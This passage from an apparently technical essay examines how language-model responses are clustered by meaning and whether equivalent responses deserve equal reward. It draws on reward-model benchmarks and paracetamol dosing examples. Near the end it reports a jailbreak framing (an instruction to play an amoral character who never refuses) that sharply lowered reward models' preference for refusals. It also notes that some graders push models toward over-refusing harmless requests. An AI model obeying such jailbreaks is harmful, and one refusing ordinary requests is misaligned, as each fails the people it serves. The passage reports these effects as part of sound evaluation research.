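A rule that joined any two responses with a cosine above 0.8 would therefore wrongly join between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas. The 20% figure is the better evidence because its labels come from the text alone, while the 32% figure uses embeddings to check embeddings. Part of the similarity may come from a writing style that the models share, and separating it out would require human responses to the same prompts. This hardly matters for clustering model outputs, which will all have that style.

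The number of clusters was just as unstable. On 2,150 metaphors for time, one algorithm found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on how many dimensions of the embeddings it used, while two others found five and four. A language model that labelled what each response compared time to found that 90% used a river. So many of the 42 clusters must have divided river metaphors by something other than the basic comparison, such as wording or elaboration.

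### Training an encoder to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues intended their encoder, which reads each answer together with the question, to fix the operator. They started with ten Llama 3.1 8B answers to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions and kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one wrong one.

From each question, training draws a right answer as the anchor $a$, another right answer $p$ and a wrong answer $n$. With $\phi$ for an embedding, the loss is

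$$\max\big(0,\; \langle \phi_a, \phi_n \rangle - \langle \phi_a, \phi_p \rangle + 0.2\big).$$

If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.7 and the anchor and the wrong answer have a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.1. The loss reaches zero only when the first similarity exceeds the second by at least 0.2. The wrong answer comes from the same question and usually shares its topic and phrasing, so the encoder has to distinguish the answers by the words that state the fact.

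The choice of wrong answers used in training made a large difference. With one of the simpler aggregators, the encoder's average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.759. It fell to 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, and to 0.650 when training only pulled pairs of right answers together without pushing any answers apart. That was worse than the untrained encoder, which scored 0.679. Removing the question from the input had a much smaller effect, lowering the score to 0.742.

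The encoder improved results in 120 of 126 settings, which covered seven existing scoring methods, each tested on 18 combinations of model and dataset. Average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.68 to 0.76 for the best method. Semantic entropy rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.488, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.719 on WebQuestions, but it gained only 0.029 on one set of questions about images. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length of answers, whereas earlier studies usually asked for brief ones, so the NLI model's trouble with length probably did more harm here than it would have in those studies.

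This is good evidence that poor comparisons were hurting the methods' performance. It doesn't establish that the new clusters are accurate, because the scores measure how well a method predicts wrong answers, not how well its clusters match human ones. In the table of answer pairs, the scores after retraining come from different questions than the training data, but from the same dataset and answering model.

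Those scores also make it hard to set a threshold. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if their similarity is above 0.5. The Darwin and Wallace pairs average 0.45, and the pairs of bare answers and full sentences average 0.57. Both averages are close to the threshold, so some pairs in each set are probably grouped wrongly. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved error detection from 0.724 to 0.751 for the count-based version, but it would also separate the typical bare answer from its full sentence. The best threshold for predicting errors may therefore be a poor one for recognising that two answers agree.

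It is also unclear how well the encoder groups wrong answers with each other, because training never used two wrong answers as a matching pair. Hoche and colleagues argue that it learned to recognize agreement rather than truth. They cite a similarity of 0.98 between "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France", but this is only one example, and an easy one because the two sentences use almost the same words.

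### From wrong comparisons to wrong clusters

A difference of style is enough to change the paracetamol example. Ten answers fell into clusters of six (4,000 mg), three (3,000 mg) and one (8,000 mg), with an entropy of 0.90 nats. Suppose that four of the six give only the figure and two put it in a longer sentence with a warning about the liver. If the NLI model separates them, the clusters have four, two, three and one members, and the entropy is

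$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28 \text{ nats}.$$

The model now looks much less certain, although it gave the same doses. If the six had split into three pairs, the wrong figure of 3,000 mg would have formed the largest cluster. A false merge makes the model look more certain. If the 8,000 mg answer joined the original six, the entropy would fall to 0.61.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose that one long answer giving 4,000 mg is placed alone, while "8,000 mg" is grouped with the five short answers that say "4,000 mg". The clusters again have six, three and one members, so the entropy is exactly 0.90. The entropy estimate is perfect even though a correct answer is isolated and a dangerous one is grouped with the majority. Accurate entropy estimates are therefore weak evidence that the clusters could serve as classes of equal reward.

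Clustering can go wrong even when each comparison is reasonable. Liang and colleagues assume a transitive relation, but a looser test may not be transitive, as the answers about spacing and the liver showed. The result can be worse when the answers conflict. Given the answers "4,000 mg", "3,000 to 4,000 mg, depending on the person" and "3,000 mg", a lenient judge might match the range with either figure but not match the two figures with each other.

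The greedy procedure then gives three different results depending on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg with the range; 3,000 mg alone |
| 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg with the range; 4,000 mg alone |
| the range | all three together |

If the responses are in random order, each result is equally likely. Later answers are judged against a cluster's first member, even when the judge is an LLM. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) uses a prompted language model to decide entailment, but still compares each new response with only the first member of a cluster.

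One way to remove the dependence on order is to compare all the pairs and put any two linked responses in the same cluster. Gautam and colleagues do this with both kinds of comparison, linking answers that entail each other or whose embeddings are similar enough. However, this method allows chaining. If A links to B and B to C, then A and C share a cluster however different they are. In the paracetamol example, if one of the six answers gave the range, it would join them to the three that say 3,000 mg. The clusters would then have nine members and one, and the entropy would drop from 0.90 to 0.33.

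Chaining gets worse as the number of responses grows, because one mistaken link is enough to join two clusters. Clusters of six and three responses have 18 pairs between them. If each pair independently had a 2% chance of being linked by mistake, the clusters would merge about 30% of the time. In a GRPO group of 64, two clusters of 32 have 1,024 pairs between them. A 2% error rate would make a merge practically certain, and even a 0.1% rate would merge them about 64% of the time. Requiring a response to match every member of a cluster would prevent chaining, but then a single missed match would cause a false split.

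### Long responses

All of these problems get worse as responses get longer. Two responses entail each other only if each supports everything in the other. Suppose each response makes 20 claims, and each claim has a 95% chance of being supported by the other response. If those chances were independent, the two responses would entail each other only about 13% of the time. A single verdict also doesn't show which claims agree.

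*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Tell me about Einstein". One response may focus on his scientific work and another on his private life, so they can differ greatly without contradicting each other. When the researchers compared sentences from one response with other responses to the same prompt, the NLI model labelled 40% to 70% of them neutral. Semantic entropy was a weak guide to factual accuracy on these texts. For Llama 3 70B, its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 on biographies and −0.03 on a more varied set of topics, whereas a perfect uncertainty score would have a correlation of −1.

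Several methods therefore compare smaller pieces. LUQ, an earlier method, checks each sentence of a response against the other responses, and its finer version first breaks the sentences into single facts. Luo and colleagues split only some sentences. When a sentence is classified as neutral, their method measures the gap between its probabilities of entailment and contradiction. A gap above 0.1 suggests that the sentence contains something to check, so the method splits it into facts. Otherwise it skips the sentence. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the strength of the correlation from 0.57, for the version of LUQ that splits every sentence, to 0.71, and took about 60% less time.

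The method then groups the pieces by theme, giving each piece a degree of membership in every group. Replacing these partial memberships with hard clusters weakened the correlation from 0.71 to 0.53, which was worse than using no clusters (0.68). Reward classes need hard boundaries, and this result suggests that such boundaries fit long texts badly. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the groups represent themes rather than meanings.

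*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) clusters the claims themselves to measure how varied the information from different models is. Llama 3.1 70B split 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims, processing three sentences at a time. Comparing every pair of claims would have been impossible, so the method compares each claim only with its six closest matches by encoder similarity. In a trial with ten candidates per claim, 98.4% of the matches were among the first six.

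A claim joins a cluster if it and at least one member entail each other. Two claims can therefore share a cluster without entailing each other, and the method afterwards uses DBSCAN to break up the larger clusters. A language model judged samples of the resulting clusters and rated their quality 4.17 out of 5 on average. It also found that about 14% of the similar claims it checked outside a cluster belonged inside. The human ratings used to validate this judge agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between two annotators on cluster quality. The step that splits up the text also missed about one claim in every four chunks, so those claims were never clustered.

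Even if claims were clustered perfectly, we would still need a rule for grouping responses. The full paracetamol answer contains the daily limit, the number of tablets, the spacing between doses and the warning about the liver, while the bare answer contains only the limit. Requiring every claim to match separates the two answers, as strict entailment did. They go together if only the claim that answers the question has to match, but someone must first decide which claim that is.

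## If two responses mean the same, are they equally helpful and equally safe?

Even if a method sorted responses by meaning without error, whether every response in a cluster deserves the same reward would depend partly on how strict the method is. Strict mutual entailment separates a response that gives a warning from one that leaves it out, while a looser test, such as whether they give the same answer to the question, can put them in the same cluster.

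### Why wording should not move the reward

If a reward model scores one phrasing of a fact higher than another for no good reason, training makes the policy use that phrasing more often without helping users. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measures how easily this happens. The researchers started from the benchmark RewardBench, where each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. They altered the items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, then tested ten leading reward models on them.

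One item asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one names three animals. Paraphrasing changes the better response to "Shark and dolphin", and the worse one still names three animals, so the ranking should stay the same. The table shows how some of the changes affected Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten models.

| Change to the items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
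|---|---|---|
| A language model paraphrases the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Lookalike characters replace ordinary letters | 90% | 59% |
| Correct and incorrect maths solutions swap answer formats | 95% | 73% |
| Each line of correct code gets the comment "bad", each line of incorrect code "good" | 93% | 22% |
| Each line of both programs gets the comment "bad" | 93% | 93% |

Formatting explains the maths result. In RewardBench, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones always put it under a heading, so part of the model's accuracy evidently came from rewarding the box. Larger models had similar trouble. Paraphrasing lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92% to 82%. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes moved the scores a great deal even when they rarely altered the ranking. Such changes matter for classes of equal reward,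 which need equal scores and not just a stable ranking.

To reduce the effect of wording, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty. For each response $y$ with a score $s$ in the training data, a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$. Training then minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big],$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The first term charges the model for missing the score, and the second for scoring the response and its paraphrase differently. Suppose the right score is 4, and the model gives 4 to the response but 3.5 to the paraphrase. The first term is zero and the second is 2.5, as much as the model would pay for missing the score itself by about 1.6 points. This is close to a direct instruction to treat paraphrases as a class of equal reward.

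| RewardBench subset | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on the two chat subsets. Although the model had trained only on paraphrases, it was also more robust to the other changes. But it was less accurate on the original items in every subset, and on the altered safety items too. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on safety fell because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. However, the data contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on the altered reasoning items rose.

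Most of the fall in the safety score from 84.6% to 78.9% came with the paraphrased data, so the demand for equal scores may not have caused it. A third model, trained on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data without the penalty for unequal scores, scored 79.8% on the original safety items.

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. An LLM judge preferred the responses chosen by the model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of cases. This advantage remained when the two chosen responses differed in length by at most three tokens, so longer answers don't explain it. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, so human raters would have given stronger evidence.

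### Why some reward models fail on paraphrases

How a reward model computes its score can make it more or less sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds built from the same language models and trained on the same data. An explicit reward model reads the hidden state at the end of a response and turns it into a score. An implicit reward model uses the probability that a trained language model $\pi$ gives to the response, compared with the probability under a reference model:

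$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were 100% accurate on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

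Because probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of one response can lower that of another, even if both mean the same thing. Suppose "I agree" and "That matches my view" both start with a probability of 0.1, and training on the first raises it to 0.4 while the second falls to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is $0.1\ln 4 \approx 0.14$ for the first and $0.1\ln 0.5 \approx -0.07$ for the second. Conversely, lowering the probability of one way of disagreeing can raise the probability of others.

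An explicit model avoids this problem if its hidden states reflect meaning. Razin and colleagues show that, when the hidden states stay fixed, one training step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the score of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. A paraphrase whose hidden state resembles that of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one gains reward, even if it shares no words with the preferred response.

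The gap was smaller on ordinary data. The researchers trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a collection of compared responses, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Explicit models' scores fell from 75.2% to 66.5%, and implicit models' from 64.6% to 60.2%. But the implicit models did better on maths and code, which neither kind had trained on (72.0% against 62.1%), so a good reward model needs more than robustness to wording.

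### The same meaning can be more or less useful

Most of the changes in these experiments apply equally to the better and the worse response. Translating both into French should leave the better one ahead, but a French answer is not as useful as an English one to someone who reads only English. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about one of their own changes, which puts ten quotation marks on each side of a response. The meaning is the same, but the worse style could justify a lower score. They therefore test whether

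$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \quad\text{implies}\quad r(x,\tilde y_w) > r(x,\tilde y_l),$$

where $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. A reward equivalence class requires $r(x,y) = r(x,\tilde y)$, which is a stronger condition. If quotation marks cost both responses two points, the ranking survives but the equality doesn't. The prompt for writing paraphrases also asked the language model to keep the style, so the results provide little evidence about whether style itself should affect the reward.

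Two responses can pass even the strictest test for having the same meaning and still differ greatly in usefulness. "4,000 mg in 24 hours" and "4,000,000 micrograms in 1,440 minutes" entail each other, but someone with a headache and a box of 500 mg tablets can use the first much more easily. A reward for correctness should score them equally, but a reward for helpfulness should favor the first, because a reader who has to convert the units may make a mistake.

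The usefulness of a response also depends on who is asking. Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark around this in *RMGAP*. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then showed a model all four responses and had it write a new request for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best.

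In one example, two people ask what "armed robbery" means. A formal two-sentence definition suits the one preparing legal documents. A chatty explanation that describes a man waving a gun in a bank suits the other, who is planning a safety workshop for teenagers. The person preparing legal documents would have little use for the chatty response, and the teenagers might not follow the formal one.

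Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a model scores the matching response above another. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of cases in which it scores the matching response above all three others. Consistency is the share of cases in which it ranks the four responses in the same order for three phrasings of the same need.

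| Scoring method | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

Even the best methods picked the matching response only about half the time. A reward that treated all four responses as one class would do no better than choosing at random, so existing reward models already detect some differences that this reward would ignore.

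A scorer can easily produce ties when it rates responses from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B had a pairwise accuracy of only 30% with this method, well below chance, probably because it often gave both responses the same rating, which Zhou and Li count as an error. A tie would have been reasonable for the original request, which described no particular reader, but it was wrong once the request stated a need.

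This suggests a limited defence of equal rewards. Suppose that half the people who ask about armed robbery are lawyers and half are teenagers, and that one response suits lawyers and the other suits teenagers. Each response is worth 1 to the reader it suits and 0.2 to the other. If the request gives no clue about the reader, both responses have an expected value of 0.6 and deserve the same reward. If the request mentions legal documents, and this shows that the reader is a lawyer, the responses are worth 1 and 0.2. The same two responses can therefore deserve equal rewards for one prompt and different rewards for another, even though their meanings haven't changed.

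The RMGAP results should be read cautiously for two reasons. First, language models wrote the responses and the matching requests, and other models did most of the checking, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure what lawyers or teenagers prefer. Second, the four responses differ in more than style. The terse ones average 528 tokens and the verbose ones 1,117, so the longer ones surely contain claims that the shorter ones lack. Many of the responses would therefore fail a strict test for having the same meaning, though they would often pass a loose one.

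The maths and coding items avoid part of this problem, because Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct and ran the code. A correctness checker would give all four responses to one of these items the same reward. The Skywork model still matched them to the stated needs with a pairwise accuracy of 66%.

### What equivalence prompts tell the judge to ignore

Developers who use an LLM judge to compare meanings have to tell it which differences matter. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) includes an unusually explicit prompt for this. The prompt instructs the judge to compare only factual content and to ignore tone, level of detail, connotation, emphasis and order of presentation. It also instructs the judge to count two texts as equivalent if the information in one is a subset of that in the other.

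Under these rules, the bare, full and rambling paracetamol answers would probably all count as equivalent, and only the 8,000 mg answer would clearly count as different. The rules are therefore suitable for rewarding correctness but not usefulness.

The prompt suits its original purpose, which is to help combine several sampled responses into one. Ghosh and colleagues find the stretches of text that all the responses share, then use the judge to group the different versions of what comes in between. They keep the longest version from each group, so the reader still gets the detail when a short version and a detailed one count as equivalent. In a reward class, however, the short version would remain and receive the same reward as the detailed one, which can remove the incentive to provide detail.

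The same paper has a separate, stricter prompt for mathematics, under which two passages are not equivalent if one contains substantial mathematical content that the other lacks. So even one research team needed two definitions of equivalence for two kinds of text.

Published prompts also differ in how they treat expressions of doubt. Ghosh and colleagues tell the judge to distinguish "might be completed by Friday" from "will be finished by Friday", and "most experts" from "all experts". The clustering prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* ignores such hedges, although the paper is about why hedging matters to readers. The paper represents the confidence a response conveys as a distribution, because readers interpret words such as "probably" differently. The distribution's mean is the average confidence that readers perceive, and its spread shows how much they disagree.

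The method can start from meaning clusters. If six of ten answers about paracetamol say 4,000 mg, the largest cluster gives a confidence of 0.6. The method adjusts this number using past accuracy, looks up hedging phrases that convey roughly the adjusted confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Ignoring hedges during clustering does no harm here because the final step adds suitable ones, but a reward based on the clusters alone has no such step.

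The Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated confidence matches the truth, shows what this reward would miss. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Suppose readers take "It's 4,000 mg" to express a confidence of 0.95 and "I think it's 4,000 mg" to express 0.6. If the answer is right, the flat statement scores 0.0025 and the hedged one 0.16. If it is wrong, they score 0.90 and 0.36. For a model that is right 60% of the time on questions like this, the averages are

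$$0.6(0.0025) + 0.4(0.9025) \approx 0.36 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6(0.16) + 0.4(0.36) = 0.24.$$

The hedged answer is better on average, but the unhedged one would be better if the model were right 95% of the time. If both always receive the same reward, training won't teach the model when to hedge.

### Where small differences affect safety

Most of the differences so far affect how convenient a response is, but in answers to medical questions, differences of the same size can cause harm. The table applies a strict and a loose test of meaning to several pairs of answers about paracetamol. The last pair responds to someone who has already taken twelve 500 mg tablets today and wants to take more.

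| First response | Second response | Do they entail each other? | Do they give the same answer? | Are they equally safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4,000 mg" | "8,000 mg" | no | no | no |
| "4,000 mg" | "4,000 mg. Taking more can damage your liver." | no | yes | not for someone tempted to take more |
| "Eight 500 mg tablets" | "Eight tablets" | no | probably | not for someone with stronger tablets |
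| "4,000 mg in 24 hours" | "4,000,000 micrograms in 1,440 minutes" | yes | yes | only if the reader converts correctly |
| "I can't advise on that." | "I can't advise taking more. You're over the limit, so get medical help now, even if you feel well." | no | yes, if all refusals count as one answer | no |

The wrong digit is the easiest case because any accurate method would separate the two doses. The dropped warning and the missing tablet size are harder. Strict mutual entailment separates both pairs because only one response in each pair entails the other. This strictness is useful here because a looser test would merge them. Someone with 1,000 mg tablets who follows the advice to take eight would swallow 8,000 mg, the same dose as in the wrong answer.

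One-way entailment shows that one response leaves something out, but not whether the omission matters. "4,000 mg" also fails to entail "4,000 mg, and paracetamol is sold under many brand names", but leaving out the brand names doesn't make the response less safe. Telling a harmless omission from a harmful one here takes medical knowledge, which a test of meaning doesn't supply.

Safety can also depend on who reads the answer. Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, mention advice to give aspirin to children with flu-like symptoms. The advice sounds relevant but contradicts clinical guidance, because aspirin can cause dangerous Reye's syndrome in children. A response that recommends aspirin for a fever might be acceptable for an adult but dangerous if a parent follows it for a child. If the prompt doesn't mention age, a response that restricts the advice to adults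 is safer than one that doesn't, though both recommend the same drug.

### Evidence from medical answers

Sakib and colleagues tried to measure how often answers sound right but conflict with medical guidance. They took questions on 48 health topics from the websites of bodies such as the World Health Organization and the NHS, and compared answers from three language models with the official text. Their measures included the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts and a consistency score from an NLI model. They counted an answer as "fluent misinformation" if it had high similarity to the official text but contradicted it. This applied to 37.5% of GPT-4's answers, 64.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 14.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

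These figures probably overstate how often the answers were wrong. No clinicians checked the answers, and the researchers treated a consistency score below 0.50 as a likely contradiction, although they acknowledge that NLI models label many accurate responses as neutral. An answer that covers different but true points could therefore count as contradictory. The official texts averaged 287 words, so an answer could easily differ from them without being wrong.

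The threshold for "high similarity" may also have been low. Sakib and colleagues treat a cosine below 0.30 as a sign that an answer is off topic, but they don't give a separate threshold for high similarity. If "high" meant at least 0.30, and similarity was unrelated to consistency, we would expect rates of about 40%, 66% and 13%, which are close to the reported figures. A cosine of 0.30 is a weak sign of agreement, since answers that express quite different ideas can score far higher.

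The study is more convincing about omissions. When asked for the symptoms of COVID-19, GPT-4 mentioned respiratory and flu-like symptoms and effects on taste and smell, while the official text listed specific symptoms such as fever, cough and shortness of breath. The answer had a similarity of 0.68 to the official text and didn't contradict it, but it would not have helped people much in checking their symptoms. Sakib and colleagues also warn that similarity measures might treat "take pain medication" as equivalent to an instruction that names acetaminophen (paracetamol), the dose, the interval and the daily maximum. A judge that looks only for the central recommendation could make the same mistake.

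### How benchmarks treat refusals

Both refusals in the table decline to recommend more tablets, but only one tells the person to get help. Grouping them makes sense when measuring uncertainty, and Lamb and colleagues counted it as an error in their audit when LLM judges separated wordy refusals. But it would be correct to separate these two when assigning a reward.

Some recent benchmarks can't make this distinction when they score refusals. RewardBench's safety items usually contrast refusing with complying. For example, one prompt asks for a roofer's passport number. The better response is a short apology, and the worse one supplies a number. RMGAP avoids the issue by removing every response that contains a standard refusal phrase. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests on biographies, a response that declines to answer gets a perfect score for the share of its facts that are true and zero for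 the number of true facts it provides, regardless of what else it offers the reader.

Reward models can also stop preferring a refusal when only the framing of the request changes. Wu and colleagues put the safety prompts inside "jailbreaks", texts written to get a model to ignore its restrictions. One is an instruction to play an amoral character who never refuses. The harmful request and the two responses were otherwise the same, so the refusal should still have been preferred. With this jailbreak, the rate at which a 70-billion-parameter evaluator preferred the better response fell from 91% to 8%, and InternLM2-20B's rate fell from 87% to 32%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B barely changed, from 91% to 90%. The reliability of a class of equally good refusals therefore depends on the model that scores it.

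### Why a false merge can cost more than a false split

A method that groups responses will make both kinds of error, and a developer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. The right balance depends on what each error costs. Suppose that two responses have a probability $p$ of lying on opposite sides of a safety boundary. Merging them wrongly costs $M$ and splitting them wrongly costs $S$. Merging has the lower expected cost only if

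$$pM < (1-p)S, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{S}{S+M}.$$

If wrongly merging two responses is as bad as wrongly keeping them separate, merging makes sense whenever the responses are more likely than not to be equally safe. If a false merge is 99 times as bad, merging makes sense only when the chance of a difference in safety is below 1%. The better methods in the test by McCabe and colleagues disagreed with a human annotator on about 15% of pairs, so their judgments can't establish that the chance is that low.

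The harms are unequal because merging a dangerous response with a correct one can make the dangerous one more likely. Consider a policy that gives a correct dose with probability 0.50, a dangerous dose with probability 0.05, and a harmless but useless answer with probability 0.45. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and useless ones earn 0. The ideal solution with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for a reward of 1 is about 7.4.

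The probability of the dangerous dose rises from 5% to 8.2% if a false merge gives it the same reward as the correct one, and falls to 1.2% if it is in a separate class and gets a reward of 0. With *DeepSeekMath*'s much smaller $\beta$ of 0.04, it rises to 9.1% in the first case and falls to practically zero in the second. The false merge therefore causes training to promote the dangerous answer along with the correct one.

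A false split between two phrasings of the correct dose does less damage. If both phrasings get a reward of 1, the split changes nothing. If one gets 1 and the other 0.9, the odds between them shift by a factor of 1.2 with $\beta = 0.5$ and by a factor of 12 with $\beta = 0.04$. The larger shift would make the model's wording much less varied, but users would still get the right dose.

This argument justifies splitting responses only on differences that could hurt someone. For tone or format, the two errors may be about equally serious. Splits can also cause harm if the reward penalises the separated class. A grader that marked down every dose without a warning would teach the model to add warnings for pharmacists who only want to check a figure. A grader that marked down every plain answer on a sensitive subject would push the model towards refusing, and someone who only wanted a definition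 of armed robbery might not get one. RMGAP takes its safety prompts from collections of harmless requests that look alarming, which other researchers assembled because models refuse such requests too often.

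## Can responses that mean different things be equally good?

Responses can also deserve the same reward without sharing a meaning, as "red" and "green" do in the rainbow question. The same is true of longer responses, such as two proofs that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. One proof uses induction. The claim holds for $n=1$, and adding the next odd number to $n^2$ gives $n^2+2n+1=(n+1)^2$. The other uses averages. The first and last numbers, 1 and $2n-1$, have an average of $n$, as do the second and the second-last, and so on, so the $n$ numbers add up to $n \times n$. Both proofs deserve full marks, but they share almost no steps. Two bedtime stories, one about a fox and one about a lighthouse, can also be equally good, though they have even less in common.

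In the best case, every meaning cluster lies inside one reward equivalence class, but a class may contain many clusters, such as the seven colours of the rainbow. If a policy wrote 64 different good stories, each would be its own cluster, and the clusters would not help decide which stories deserve equal rewards. Real clusters can also span more than one class, since the same dose written in milligrams and in micrograms has the same meaning but is not equally useful in both forms.

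### Testing reward models on questions with many right answers

The rainbow question comes from Ties, one of the six subsets of RewardBench 2. Ties has 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked them manually. In the other subsets, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model earns a point by scoring the correct one highest. A Ties prompt has several correct answers, so it needs a different scoring method.

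It combines two conditions. First, every correct answer $c$ must score higher than every wrong answer $w$. Second, the gap between the correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min_c r(x,c) - \max_w r(x,w) \;>\; \max_c r(x,c) - \min_c r(x,c).$$

A model that meets the second condition also meets the first, because the spread can't be negative. The table applies both conditions to invented scores for three correct and two wrong answers to the rainbow question.

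| Scorer | Red | Green | Violet | Pink (wrong) | Brown (wrong) | Gap | Spread | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | both |
| B | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | first only |
| C | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | neither |
| D | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

Scorer B never scores a wrong answer above a right one, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But it separates red from violet, which are both right, by four points, and violet from pink, which is wrong, by only one. Malik and colleagues want the signal towards correct answers to be stronger than the signal towards fewer kinds of correct answer. The gap matters as well as the spread because a scorer that ties everything, like Scorer D, treats all right answers equally but doesn't separate them from wrong ones.

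A can pass the test while giving very unequal rewards, whereas a reward equivalence class needs a spread of zero. If we multiply all of A's scores by five, the gap becomes 11 and the spread 4, so A still passes. But with a difference of 4, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of raters would choose red over violet.

The test also gets harder as the number of right answers grows, because a scorer fails if it scores even one answer badly. If each right answer independently had a 95% chance of outscoring all the wrong ones, a scorer would meet the first condition 86% of the time with three right answers and 70% of the time with seven.

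### Strong reward models with weak scores on Ties

Some models that score well on other subsets of RewardBench 2 score much lower on Ties. The table gives some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report. The Focus subset tests whether a model prefers an on-topic response, and Precise Instructions tests whether it detects when a response breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u".

| Model | Overall | Focus | Precise Instructions | Ties |
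|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 96.8 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 96.4 | 50.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 96.6 | 46.3 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 75.4 | 92.1 | 54.4 | 67.2 |

All six models did worse on Precise Instructions than on Ties, so Ties isn't the hardest subset. The subsets also use different scoring rules, so a drop from 96.6 to 67.4 doesn't measure how much harder Ties is. Comparisons between models on the same subset are safer. The smallest Skywork model in the table beats Claude Opus 4 by 10 points on Focus but loses to it by 16 on Ties. The model with the best overall score does worse on Ties than nine of the other 20 models in the full list. These results suggest that recognising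 the best response and treating equally good responses alike are somewhat separate skills.

Training data can make a large difference to scores on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on two collections of preferences. The best model scored 62.4 with the first collection alone, 56.0 with the second, and 87.6 with both. The second collection is less than a third the size of the first, so the added variety probably helped more than the added quantity. But the same combination added only about five points for models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so combining the collections doesn't reliably produce a large gain.

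Explicit criteria may help too. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives written rules for judging responses from human preference data and gives them to an LLM judge. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rules raised the score on Ties from 56.86% to 82.35%, but the score on Focus rose by only 0.2 points. The two Ties figures match 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, which suggests that they are simple pass rates and may not be comparable with the weighted scores in the table.

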